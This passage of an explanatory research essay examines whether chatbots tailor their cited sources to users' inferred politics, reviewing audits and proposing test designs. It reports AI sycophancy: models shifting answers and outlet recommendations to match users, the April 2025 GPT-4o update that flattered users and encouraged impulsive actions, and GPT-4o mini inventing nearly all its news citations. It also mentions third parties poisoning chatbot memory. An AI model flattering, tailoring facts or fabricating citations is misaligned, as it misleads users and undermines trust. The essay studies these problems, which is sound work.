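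The experiment also suggests that ChatGPT may save some political views to memory more readily than others. After it had saved the Democratic persona's views on abortion, it saved her support for diversity programmes from a single message. It had not saved the Republican persona's opposition to these programmes after 20 messages, and did so only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember. The experiment used one account for each side, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is typical, ChatGPT would have better information for tailoring answers to some users than to others.

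### Tests that recorded the sources

In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) recorded which outlets models named. They asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to prove or disprove 12 political statements using a list of ten outlets, of which four leaned left, three were centrist and three leaned right. They gave each model each statement 160 times and told it whether the statement was true or false.

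Of the ten outlets on the list, GPT-4o mini and Claude mostly named the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and rarely named Fox News, the *New York Post* or the *Washington Examiner*. Gemini usually named none of the ten. The list had one more left-leaning outlet than right-leaning ones, too small an imbalance to explain this pattern. The outlets may also have differed in how much they had published about these claims.

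GPT-4o mini invented most of the citations. For 3,990 of the 4,096 headlines it attributed to a named outlet, a news search found nothing similar from that outlet. A search system therefore probably didn't cause the lean, though one might have in the news citations from *Search Arena*. The model apparently associated certain outlets with credible fact-checking and made up articles for them.

Proma and colleagues describe the 160 answers to each statement as repetitions and report no comparison between users with different politics. One caption in the paper refers to outputs "for the same person", but the outlet counts combine all the answers. The study is therefore evidence of a fixed source slant, but it does not show whether the models would have chosen Fox News more often for a conservative user.

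In a more recent experiment, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) varied the user's politics and recorded citations from real web searches. In their paper, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, they wanted to know how easily someone could plant false content where AI search would cite it. They knew of no earlier study of how personalization affects citations in such systems.

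In May 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about the positions of five American and eight Japanese political parties on subjects such as economic regulation. They asked each question with three user profiles: one politically neutral and uninformed, one progressive and well informed, and one conservative and well informed. They then sorted the citations in the 3,861 answers into five types of publisher: the party's own websites, rival parties' websites, sites where anyone can publish, media and other companies, and academic or government sources.

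The user's profile made almost no difference to the mix of publishers. Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible, was 0.020 for the American parties and 0.019 for the Japanese ones, and neither result was statistically significant. V was 0.361 for whether an American party was in power or in opposition, so the experiment could clearly detect large changes in citations.

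However, like the "US news" category in *Search Arena*, these types don't separate sources by political leaning, so *National Review* and *The Nation* both count as media. The questions also left little room for a preference between magazines, because the obvious source for a party's position is the party itself. For the American questions, 67% of GPT-5's citations were to the party's own sites.

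Political matching could show up only in citations of rival parties' websites. A model might cite Republican pages to a conservative who asks about Democrats, and Democratic pages to a progressive who asks about Republicans. Combining questions about all the parties could hide this, because each user profile would receive a similar total of rival-party citations. Mochizuki and Noguchi therefore also compared questions about parties that matched the user's ideology with questions about parties that opposed it.

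For the American parties, this comparison gave a V of 0.086 for Gemini and 0.103 for Claude. Both were statistically significant, though the paper describes them as small. GPT-5's V of 0.081 was not significant, because it cited so few pages that chance would produce about the same value. With two equal groups of users and two equally common types of source, a V of 0.1 means that one group gets a type of source 55% of the time and the other 45%. A difference of that size could matter if it reflected political matching. But a conservative's matching and opposing questions concern different parties, and the party itself can affect which publishers a model cites. A cleaner test would compare the citations that conservatives and progressives get when asking about the same party.

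### From adaptation to its cause

These experiments show that models can infer a user's politics from indirect information and change their answers accordingly, which the argument requires. They do not show that models also change the political leaning of the sources they cite. That seems plausible, given how readily some models omitted one side's evidence, but those models had no sources to choose from. When Mochizuki and Noguchi let models choose sources, they didn't measure the sources' politics.

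The experiments also don't show that reward training caused the adaptation. A model could learn it from ordinary text, where people writing for conservatives tend to cite different magazines from people writing for progressives. Developers also train models to use what they know about a user, and a model may treat a detailed profile as a request to do so. Since Perez and colleagues found political sycophancy in models before RLHF training, a finished model's response to a profile can't show how much, if anything, reward training added.

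## What audits of deployed chatbots have found

Researchers can also test a deployed chatbot by posing as different kinds of user and comparing its responses. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, came closest to observing source-selection sycophancy this way. In their study, simulated users argued about politics with ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and both chatbots recommended different news outlets to liberals and conservatives.

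### News recommendations for simulated users

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, simulated the users. The researchers wrote five personas, from an anti-establishment progressive to a right-wing populist, and gave each one a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. They ran each of the 15 versions 100 times in January and February 2026. The simulated users argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety but never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it. The ChatGPT conversations used GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

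The researchers grouped the recommended outlets by the political ratings that AllSides gives them. In the results for Grok, each column divides the recommendations of one type of outlet among the five users, so 20% in every cell would mean no tailoring:

| Simulated user | Left | Lean left | Centre | Lean right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 60% | 20% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Mainstream liberal | 21% | 43% | 25% | 7% | 1% |
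| Centrist | 12% | 24% | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| Mainstream conservative | 4% | 8% | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Right-wing populist | 3% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 52% |

Grok made 95% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservative users and 3% to the two liberal users. ChatGPT also tailored its recommendations, but it suggested liberal and centrist outlets to users across the political spectrum. Grok suggested conservative outlets, especially Fox News, to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did. Each chatbot therefore seems to have combined a fixed slant with some tailoring to the user.

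These percentages don't show how large the source gap was, because they leave out how often Grok recommended each type of outlet. Suppose outlets are rated from −2 (left) to +2 (right). If Grok recommended all five types equally often, the gap between the progressive and the populist would be about 2.5 points. If 80% of its recommendations were centrist outlets and the rest were split equally among the other four types, the same percentages would produce a gap of about 0.9.

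The personas' instructions also make the result harder to interpret. They described the populist as "contemptuous of legacy media" and the mainstream conservative as believing that news coverage tilts against conservatives. If the simulated users expressed these views in conversation, Grok could have steered them away from CNN in response, without inferring anything from their views on immigration. The user profile that mentioned Fox News in the experiment on identity and opinion raises the same problem.

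Recommending an outlet is also a different task from citing one. Someone who asks what to read is partly asking what they would like, so a good recommendation can take their taste into account. A citation is supposed to support a claim, and the strength of that support doesn't depend on who is reading. A chatbot might recommend *National Review* to the restaurant owner and still cite the Congressional Budget Office when she asks how minimum-wage rises affect jobs.

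### Books, restaurants and real conversations

Bisbee and colleagues also collected recommendations of books and restaurants. They classified 61 authors by political leaning, who accounted for about half of the book recommendations. Grok gave 65% of its recommendations of left-leaning authors to the progressive user and 1% to each conservative user. ChatGPT spread its recommendations of left-leaning authors more evenly, giving 29% to the progressive user and 14% to the populist user, and it seldom recommended right-leaning authors to anyone.

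An author's own politics did not always determine who got the recommendation. The researchers classified George Orwell as centrist, yet the populist received 66% of ChatGPT's recommendations of his books and 62% of Grok's. The chatbots seem to have learned what kind of person likes to quote Orwell, and a model could similarly match news outlets to users based on who reads them, without learning the outlets' own political leanings.

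For most types of restaurant, politics made little difference. But the progressive received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food and vegan restaurants, while each of the other users received between 13% and 20%. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the models learned such stereotypes from their training text. Raters seem unlikely to have taught a model to send progressives to vegan restaurants, and the association between conservatives and Fox News could come from the same text. Reward training might strengthen this tendency, but the audit did not compare models before and after that training.

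The abstract of *AI Pandering* also reports that the chatbots converged toward users' initial views in 60% to 90% of conversations. The simulated user decided when this had happened and ended the conversation with a code word. GPT-4o then read the conversations to check that the users hadn't changed their own views, and in most conditions it judged that the user had held its position more than 85% of the time.

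Agreement is not necessarily sycophancy, though. One of the liberal positions was that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, and a chatbot that agrees with this may simply be accurate. One of the populist positions was that people have a right to question official medical claims, which few people would dispute.

The evidence on tone is inconsistent. *AI Pandering* states in its Research Square abstract that pandering is strongest among extreme and confrontational users. But the agreement rates in the supplement seem to contradict this, ranging from 50% to 89% for confrontational users and from 68% to 98% for sympathetic ones.

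Factual questions give clearer evidence because the correct answer is the same for everyone. After each conversation, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT explicitly answered "no" 60% to 70% of the time after talking to the populist, compared with over 85% after talking to the centrist or liberal users. Many of the other answers to conservatives were hedged, for example by saying that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. But ChatGPT almost always rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, whichever user it had talked to, and its answers on the cause of global warming didn't vary with the user's politics either.

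Bisbee and colleagues think the chatbots adapt when a question leaves room for a qualified answer. If so, they should be able to adapt their choice of sources especially easily, because many outlets report the same finding equally well and citing any of them would be defensible.

To see whether real people get similar treatment, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection that includes about 838,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT. They compared vocabulary rather than sources, because too few conversations contained all three of a sign of the user's politics, a request for recommendations and a named outlet. Using 60 pairs of terms such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", they scored each side of a conversation from −1 for liberal wording to +1 for conservative wording.

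Across 7,674 conversations, a one-point rise in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point rise in ChatGPT's, and controlling for the topic, the country and the version of ChatGPT barely changed this. Some of the association may be ordinary repetition, since anyone who answers a question about "voter fraud" is likely to repeat the phrase. The association was stronger, at 0.42, between different conversations with the same person. Many of these users switched between liberal and conservative vocabulary, so ChatGPT was probably responding more to their current wording than to any settled estimate of their politics.

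WildChat also suggests that strong political cues are uncommon. In several hundred thousand conversations, the researchers found only 39 users who explicitly called themselves liberal and three who called themselves conservative. The simulated users argued for consistent positions over many messages, which real users rarely do, so Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit for ordinary use. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and had not yet been peer reviewed.

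### Slants that all users share

Minici, Consonni and colleagues found no such matching in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025), an audit that retrieved real news articles. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, for the latest news on 24 subjects. They compared the models' outlets with those that Google News returned for the same subjects, using ratings of political leaning and factual reliability from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

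GPT-4o-Mini and Claude returned more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, and Gemini returned slightly more left-leaning ones. These results can be consistent with Yang's finding that models cite far more left-leaning than right-leaning news, because a model can cite more right-leaning outlets than Google News does and still cite mostly left-leaning ones. The two studies also used different models and rating systems.

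The models also cited different kinds of source. GPT-4o-Mini returned about 11 different outlets per subject, compared with about 20 for Google News. Claude tended to cite official and campaigning organisations, such as the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The researchers then repeated the audit with a system prompt that described the reader's age, sex, wealth and political leaning (left or right), in all 16 combinations. The results did not change significantly for any of the descriptions, or for all the right-leaning readers combined.

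This is evidence against a large effect in news searches, but the audit could have missed a small one. Minici and colleagues tested whether each group's results differed from those obtained with no description. If left-leaning readers got slightly more left-leaning outlets and right-leaning readers slightly more right-leaning ones, neither group might differ significantly from the baseline even though the two differed from each other. The audit also ignored users' histories, a limitation the researchers list.

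The contrast with *AI Pandering* may come from the task. A request for the latest news on a subject produces the same search query for every reader, and the model can choose only among the pages returned, whereas a model asked for a recommendation can name any outlet it has learned about. Mochizuki and Noguchi, who also recorded citations from real searches, likewise found that a user's profile made almost no difference to the types of publisher cited. The cues also differed, since a one-word label such as "right" is much weaker than a long argument about immigration and contains no complaints about the media.

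Other audits have measured the slant of chatbots' arguments instead of their sources. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers. A *Washington Post* analysis found that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both sides' perspectives, according to Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*

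A test by the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch suggests that chatbots pull people away from the extremes. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, he found that Grok nudges users toward the centre-right and that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge them toward the centre-left. A chatbot with one fixed position would nudge every user toward that position. It would moderate partisans whose views were more extreme than its own, rather than tell them what they already think.

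A fixed slant toward certain outlets may also reflect their trustworthiness. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) examined whether models praised or criticised users' stated intentions. Its results for news sources indicated that an outlet's trustworthiness mattered more than its ideology, although a simple analysis suggested a bias against the political right. An auditor therefore has to compare outlets of similar quality before calling the slant political.

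### Other reasons two people see different sources

If someone collected the chat histories of the union organiser and the restaurant owner and found that their chatbots had cited different magazines, source-selection sycophancy would be one of several possible explanations.

Most obviously, the two may word their questions differently. The owner might ask about "government wage mandates" and the organiser about "a living wage". As with WebGPT's questions about the moon landing, different search terms are likely to bring back different pages, whatever the chatbot has inferred about either person's politics. Earlier audits of ordinary search engines mostly found that the query affected the results more than the searcher's identity did. A chatbot, however, writes its own search query and may use the rest of the conversation to do so, so two people who type the same question could still trigger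 different searches.

The sources a user sees also depend on the chatbot. In February 2026, Suzgun and Zou put 2,100 questions about the day's BBC reports to six chatbots (*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI, 2026). Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. They think this almost certainly reflects differences in search technology as well as the BBC's restrictions on AI companies, because companies that respect the restrictions will cite the BBC less. If conservatives tended to use Grok and progressives tended to use ChatGPT, the two groups would see different sources even if neither chatbot adjusted its answers to users' politics.

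Language has a similar effect. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited the English-language Wikipedia more often than any other site, including every Hindi news outlet. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have made English sources more common. Location could matter within a country too, because a search about a minimum-wage rise in one city may return that city's newspapers.

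Answers also change over time. During the months in which Cen and colleagues collected answers to election questions, the traits that models associated with each candidate shifted, possibly in response to the news. Fortune (2025) reported that Joe Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent" after Kamala Harris replaced him. Someone who compares a conservative's answers from June with a progressive's from August could mistake a change caused by the news for a response to the user's politics.

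Chatbots with memory can also use information from earlier conversations in new ones. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The system had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. Besides facts, the entries recorded people's goals, intentions and beliefs, and 28% contained information that European privacy law classifies as sensitive. The restaurant owner may therefore have given her chatbot a political cue months earlier without knowing that it had saved one.

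A chatbot's memory doesn't always give it an accurate picture of a user's politics. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that participants in the interaction context research mentioned earlier said models had understood their political views correctly about half the time. Conversation history made models more likely to mirror a user's perspective only when it revealed something about the user's politics. Penn State adds that a short user profile stored in memory produced the largest increase in agreeableness. Many people's histories would therefore give a model little to mirror, and some would lead it to mirror views the user doesn't hold.

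A chatbot's memory can also change its recommendations for reasons unrelated to the user's politics. Columbia Journalism Review warns that third parties can manipulate what a chatbot remembers and so bias what it later recommends, including news. An outlet could then appear often in one person's answers because somebody planted a preference for it.

Finally, the user may have asked for congenial sources. If the restaurant owner writes in her custom instructions that she prefers conservative magazines, a chatbot that cites *National Review* is following them. That may or may not be good for her, but it is not a hidden effect of training. The case is harder when a user has stated political opinions without mentioning sources. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's personas did this, and ChatGPT carried their politics into answers on other subjects. A developer could call that helpful personalization or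 sycophancy, depending on what the user wanted from the feature.

An audit of chat histories can't separate these causes, because they occur together in ordinary use. Separating them requires an experiment that keeps the search results and the wording the same.

### What happened with GPT-4o

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025 became a public example of excessive agreement. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly, so it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

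The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the reward come from the same users who wrote the prompts. A user who has just described a plan or an opinion may click thumbs-up because the answer approved of it.

OpenAI drew much the same conclusion in a post saying that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the later post, OpenAI suspected several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One involved memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

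The incident concerned flattery and agreement, and neither post mentions citations. But the incident shows that a major developer has used author-coupled ratings as a reward in a product that the developer says has 500 million weekly users.

Thumbs ratings would also be a poor way to teach a preference between two magazines. A user rates one answer at a time and never sees the same answer citing the other magazine. Training would have to isolate the effect of the source using ratings of many different answers, and most of those ratings depend on something else. This might be possible with enough users, but a preference for answers that agree with the user would be much easier to learn.

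OpenAI's account of how the update passed its checks is more worrying. Before the launch, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI then had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

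The measures OpenAI uses in such trials include thumbs ratings and users' choices between answers. The company had just added the same kind of approval to the training, so a model could pass the trials because it pleased people too much. Testers who read the flattery could sense that something was wrong. A model that matched sources to its users would be harder to catch, because each user would see only their own citations and might find them reasonable.

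## How to test a model for this pattern

To find out whether a model matches its sources to its users, researchers have to compare the citations that different users get for the same question. Anyone who can use the model can do that. Showing that raters' preferences caused the matching is harder because it requires access to the reward model, to earlier versions of the language model and, for the strongest evidence, to raters whose politics the researchers know.

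### Asking one question as different users

The basic test is to ask a model the same factual questions while posing as a left-leaning user, a right-leaning user and a user who gives no sign of their politics. Each question comes with the same documents for all three users, so the search engine can't affect the result. A question about the minimum wage, for example, might come with reports of one study from *National Review*, *The Nation* and a news agency, and an instruction to cite one of them.

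The source gap is the difference between the average source-leaning scores of the outlets cited to the two political users. With *Q* questions, and positive scores for right-leaning outlets, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\bar{s}_{q,\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{q,\text{left}}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_{q,\text{right}}$ is the average score of the outlets cited to the right-leaning user on question *q*. A model that cites outlets averaging −0.2 to everyone has a fixed source slant and a gap of zero. If the averages are −0.15 for the left-leaning user, −0.10 for the unidentified user and +0.05 for the right-leaning user, the gap is 0.20, and three-quarters of it comes from the model's response to the right-leaning user.

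A test of sources should vary the user's political identity and stated opinion separately, as *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* did. These cues shouldn't name outlets or complain about the media, since a model could treat either as a request about which sources to cite. It also helps to include a user with a non-political profile, such as a keen gardener, to see how much citations change in response to any profile.

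Because outlets differ in what they write as well as in their names, researchers can write new articles for the test and rotate the outlets' names among them, so that each name appears equally often on each text. They should also shuffle the order of the documents, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

A clearly positive gap would show that the model matches sources to users, but not why. A gap close to zero, with a small margin of error, would be evidence that the argument doesn't hold for that model and those cues, but only if the model could tell the users apart. Researchers can check this by asking the model, in separate conversations, to guess each user's politics. The evidence against the argument would be strongest if the model changed its stance to suit the users but still cited the same sources.

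### Scoring the outlets

An audience-based score places an outlet according to who shares it. Yang applied scores of this kind to *Search Arena*, where they covered 98.6% of the news citations. The scores come from *DomainDemo* (2025), by Yang, Goel and colleagues, which describes the audiences of over 129,000 websites from links shared between 2011 and 2022.

Audience scores fit the question well, because outlets that mostly Republicans share are probably ones that Republicans find congenial. But Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) point out in *Whose Side Are You On?* that sharing-based methods ignore the content of the material, work poorly for material that few people share, and have become expensive to update since Twitter turned into X. A score for a whole website also doesn't distinguish its news reports from its opinion columns.

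Editorial ratings instead depend on people reading the material. At Ad Fontes, at least three experts from across the political spectrum rate each article from −42 (extreme left) to +42 (extreme right), and anything beyond 14 in either direction counts as skewed. AllSides combines expert reviews with blind surveys and independent reviews. Because this work is slow, editorial ratings cover fewer outlets.

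I would not trust a source gap that appeared under only one kind of score, since it might depend on a few disputed outlets.

 Researchers should choose a main score and its cut-offs before they collect any answers, then repeat the analysis with the other kind.

Researchers should score outlets' quality separately from their political lean, because a model could also give one side worse outlets. Yang used ratings by Lin and colleagues (2023), which combine the judgments of NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and other assessors into a score from 0 to 1 for 11,520 websites. These ratings covered only 80.8% of the news citations in *Search Arena*. When researchers supply the documents, they can use only rated outlets, which avoids missing scores, and pair left-leaning outlets with right-leaning ones of similar quality.

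### Keeping the claim the same

When a model's stance shifts with the user, the source gap will partly reflect opinion sycophancy. The simplest solution is to give the model a fixed claim, such as "Small increases eliminate few jobs, and larger ones carry more risk", along with documents that all support it, and ask it only to choose a citation. Any remaining gap is a difference in the sources it cites for the same claim. Running the test with free answers as well shows how much the stance contributes. If the gap is 0.20 with free answers and 0.02 with a fixed claim, the model is mostly choosing sources that fit its stance, and the developer should work on opinion sycophancy first.

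Sorting free answers by stance afterwards is less reliable, especially with an automated grader. Haroon and colleagues found that showing a language model the source of an item could shift the political label it gave the item toward the source's politics. A grader might therefore rate the same sentence as more conservative when it cites *National Review*. Adjusting for stance would then remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure. Hiding the outlets' names from the grader prevents this, but the grader can still mislabel answers. Without worked examples, GPT-4o labelled only 50% to 69% of items correctly as liberal, neutral or conservative, depending on the dataset.

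### How many answers the test needs

Rare citations take many answers to measure. Suppose a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of answers to left-leaning users cite a right-leaning outlet, and a share *p*<sub>2</sub> of answers to right-leaning users do. The approximate number of answers needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 680 independent answers per group for a rise from 10% to 15%, and about 2,300 for a rise from 1% to 2%, even though the second rise doubles the share.

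The larger figure is more realistic for live search, since right-leaning outlets made up only 0.3% to 1.2% of each provider's news citations in *Search Arena*. Supplying equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents makes the test need far fewer answers. If the shares were 44% and 56%, about 270 answers per group would be enough.

The independence of the answers matters as much as their number. Asking one question 680 times would show precisely how the model treats that question, but very little about how it treats others. A better analysis averages the repeated answers, calculates one gap per question, and treats the questions as the sample. If those gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 125 questions would be enough to detect an average gap of 0.05.

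### Adding live search

Most users get citations from live search, so researchers will eventually want to test that too. But live search brings back the other possible explanations that complicate audits of deployed chatbots. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that the BBC was missing entirely from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news queries, partly because of unclear rules on access. If such rules exclude more outlets on one side than the other, the source gap can change even if the model's preferences don't.

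Yang had only the finished answers, so he could not separate the model's choices from the search system's. He describes an earlier study by Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025) that gained more control by connecting GPT-4o to a news database.

Researchers who can save the retrieved pages can also swap them, giving the model the pages it found for the right-leaning user when it answers the left-leaning user, and vice versa. If the difference in citations depends on which pages the model received, it arose during the search. If it depends on which user the model is answering, it arose when the model chose among the pages.

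A difference in the search results may still come from the model, because the model writes the queries and training can shape them. Researchers should therefore save the queries as well as the pages. They should also send all versions of a question at about the same time and from the same place.

### Swapping the outlet in front of the reward model

A source gap in a finished model could come from associations in ordinary text. To find out whether the reward encourages it, researchers can write one answer, make two copies that differ only in the outlet they name, and have the reward model score both under each political cue. Subtracting *The Nation*'s score from *National Review*'s could give any of these patterns:

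| Pattern | Left-leaning cue | No cue | Right-leaning cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference between outlets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed slant | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Matching | −0.24 | 0 | +0.24 |
| Matching and a fixed slant | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The evidence for the argument is clearest when the difference in scores changes sign, as in the third row, but matching can occur without that. In the last row, *The Nation* always scores higher. Yet if the base model quotes each magazine equally often, training with a β of 5 would lead it to quote *The Nation* in 92% of answers to the left-leaning user and 62% of answers to the right-leaning user. So researchers should also test whether the difference in scores moves toward the user's side, even if its sign stays the same.

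A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of claims and outlets, and the test should use many of both. It should also include a pair in which one answer cites a reputable outlet and the other cites a known hoax site. If the reward model scores even those two equally, it probably ignores outlets' names, in which case it can't directly reward the choice of a congenial outlet.

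A reversal would show that optimizing against this reward model favours matching. Researchers could confirm this with best-of-n sampling, by checking whether the source gap grows as n increases, as Shapira and colleagues used reward gaps to predict changes in agreement. The result would not show where the reward model learned the pattern, or whether a developer had optimized hard enough for it to reach users. Developers rarely release the reward models behind their products, so outsiders would mostly have to test public ones.

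### Comparing versions before and after preference training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Running the matched-user test on the checkpoints from just before and just after preference training shows how much the source gap changed during that stage. Yao and colleagues compared versions of open models this way to study other kinds of sycophancy.

If the gap is small before preference training and larger afterwards, that supports the argument, especially if it grew most on the questions where the reward model scored matching answers higher. If the gap was already there and stayed the same size, training on ordinary text or imitation training is the likelier cause. Preference training might also shrink the gap, for example if raters penalise answers that seem tailored to the user.

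Earlier checkpoints may be poor at following instructions, so the task should be as simple as choosing one document for a fixed sentence. Otherwise a model that has only learned to cite properly could appear to have learned to match sources to the user. The comparison also needs more data, because it measures a change in a difference. If right-leaning outlets appear in 10% of answers to both users before training, and in 10% for one user and 15% for the other afterwards, detecting that change takes about 1,250 answers in each of the four groups.

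Even a clear increase would not show that raters' taste in sources caused it. Developers often combine several reward signals, and one of them may reward agreement or general personalization. Researchers therefore have to change the raters to learn what effect they had.

### Splitting the raters by politics

To get the strongest evidence on whether raters' politics affect citations, researchers would need to run the missing experiment with separate groups of left-leaning and right-leaning raters, and extend it to a language model.

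Right-leaning and left-leaning raters would judge the same pairs of answers to political questions, with the outlets' names visible. In some pairs, the two answers should be identical except for the outlet cited. Before training a reward model, researchers should compare the two groups' choices on those pairs. If right-leaning raters chose *National Review* 56% of the time and left-leaning raters 44%, about 270 independent comparisons per group would probably reveal the difference. If a large sample showed no difference, the argument would fail for these raters, because they would have no partisan preference among sources for the model to learn.

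If there is a difference, the researchers train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. They then optimize one copy of the same base model against each reward model, with the same prompts and β, and compare which outlets the resulting models cite.

Two reward models trained on different people will differ somewhat, so the experiment needs a control. Researchers can shuffle the labels "left" and "right" among the raters, keeping each person's ratings together, and repeat the training. With 19 shuffles, if the raters' politics had no effect, the real split would produce the largest difference in the expected direction only one time in 20. Shuffling individual ratings instead would spread each rater's habits across both groups and make the control groups too similar.

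The argument is supported if the model trained on right-leaning raters' preferences cites more right-leaning outlets than its counterpart does, and the gap is wider than in the shuffled runs. A gap no wider than in those runs would count against the argument, provided the experiment was big enough to detect a preference as large as the raters showed.

This would still produce only two models with different fixed slants. To test for matching, the researchers would combine both groups' ratings and add political cues to the prompts. The cues would agree with the rater's politics in one version and be random in another. If only the agreeing cues produced a source gap, the experiment would have reproduced the whole process. It would also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that author-coupled rating produces more sycophancy.

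Researchers can't assign people their politics, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters may also differ in age, education and taste in prose. Using pairs of responses that differ only in the outlet cited removes most of this problem, but something associated with politics, rather than politics itself, could still explain the raters' choices.

### What existing evaluations measure

The main political-bias evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 do not measure a source gap. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from five political perspectives ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

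OpenAI left web search behaviour out of its political bias evaluation because it involves "separate systems for retrieval and source selection". Its estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias therefore can't rule out matched citations. The evaluation's questions also differ in substance, not just slant, which could justify different sources. Still, OpenAI's stated standard seems to cover the problem, because it allows a model to mirror the user's tone but requires its coverage and factual grounding to stay neutral.

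Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposing sides. An automated grader checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

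"Strength of evidence" is related to the choice of sources, but a model could match its sources to users and still get full marks. If it cited a strong article from *National Review* on one side and an equally strong one from *The Nation* on the other, its responses would count as even-handed by this measure. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers could add a count of the cited outlets.

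That evaluation looked at single responses, but users often reveal their politics over several messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers political even-handedness again and introduces a multi-turn evaluation of election integrity, in which Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of a set of questions about the American midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Those percentages don't show which outlets the models cited.

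Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an outside evaluation by Forum AI that included source selection among its criteria. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. Because that figure combines three faults, it doesn't show how often answers failed on source selection.

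*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on the quality of cited pages. It covers 3,996 sources collected from 12 systems, including chatbots, AI search tools and Google, using 100 questions about shopping, facts, debates and other subjects. An automated evaluator scored each page from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, neutrality, freshness, layout, the reputation of the site, and the accountability of its author and owner.

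SourceBench can help researchers choose documents of similar quality, but it does not score pages on a left–right scale or vary who is asking. Two propagandistic pages from opposite sides would both score low on neutrality, and swapping one for the other would leave the average unchanged. The evaluator's neutrality scores differed from human graders' scores by an average of 0.5 points, on a sample of only 45 pages. One SourceBench researcher is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third in the ranking.

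### When a congenial source helps the reader

A source gap is not necessarily harmful. If the restaurant owner would reject an accurate claim from *The Nation* but believe it from *National Review*, citing *National Review* may leave her better informed.

An experiment by Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, gives this objection some support. In it, 1,265 people rated how strongly they believed true and false political statements, then could revise their ratings after reading other responses. The control group read responses from three other participants, while the treatment group read responses from two other participants and one from a bot based on GPT-4o mini.

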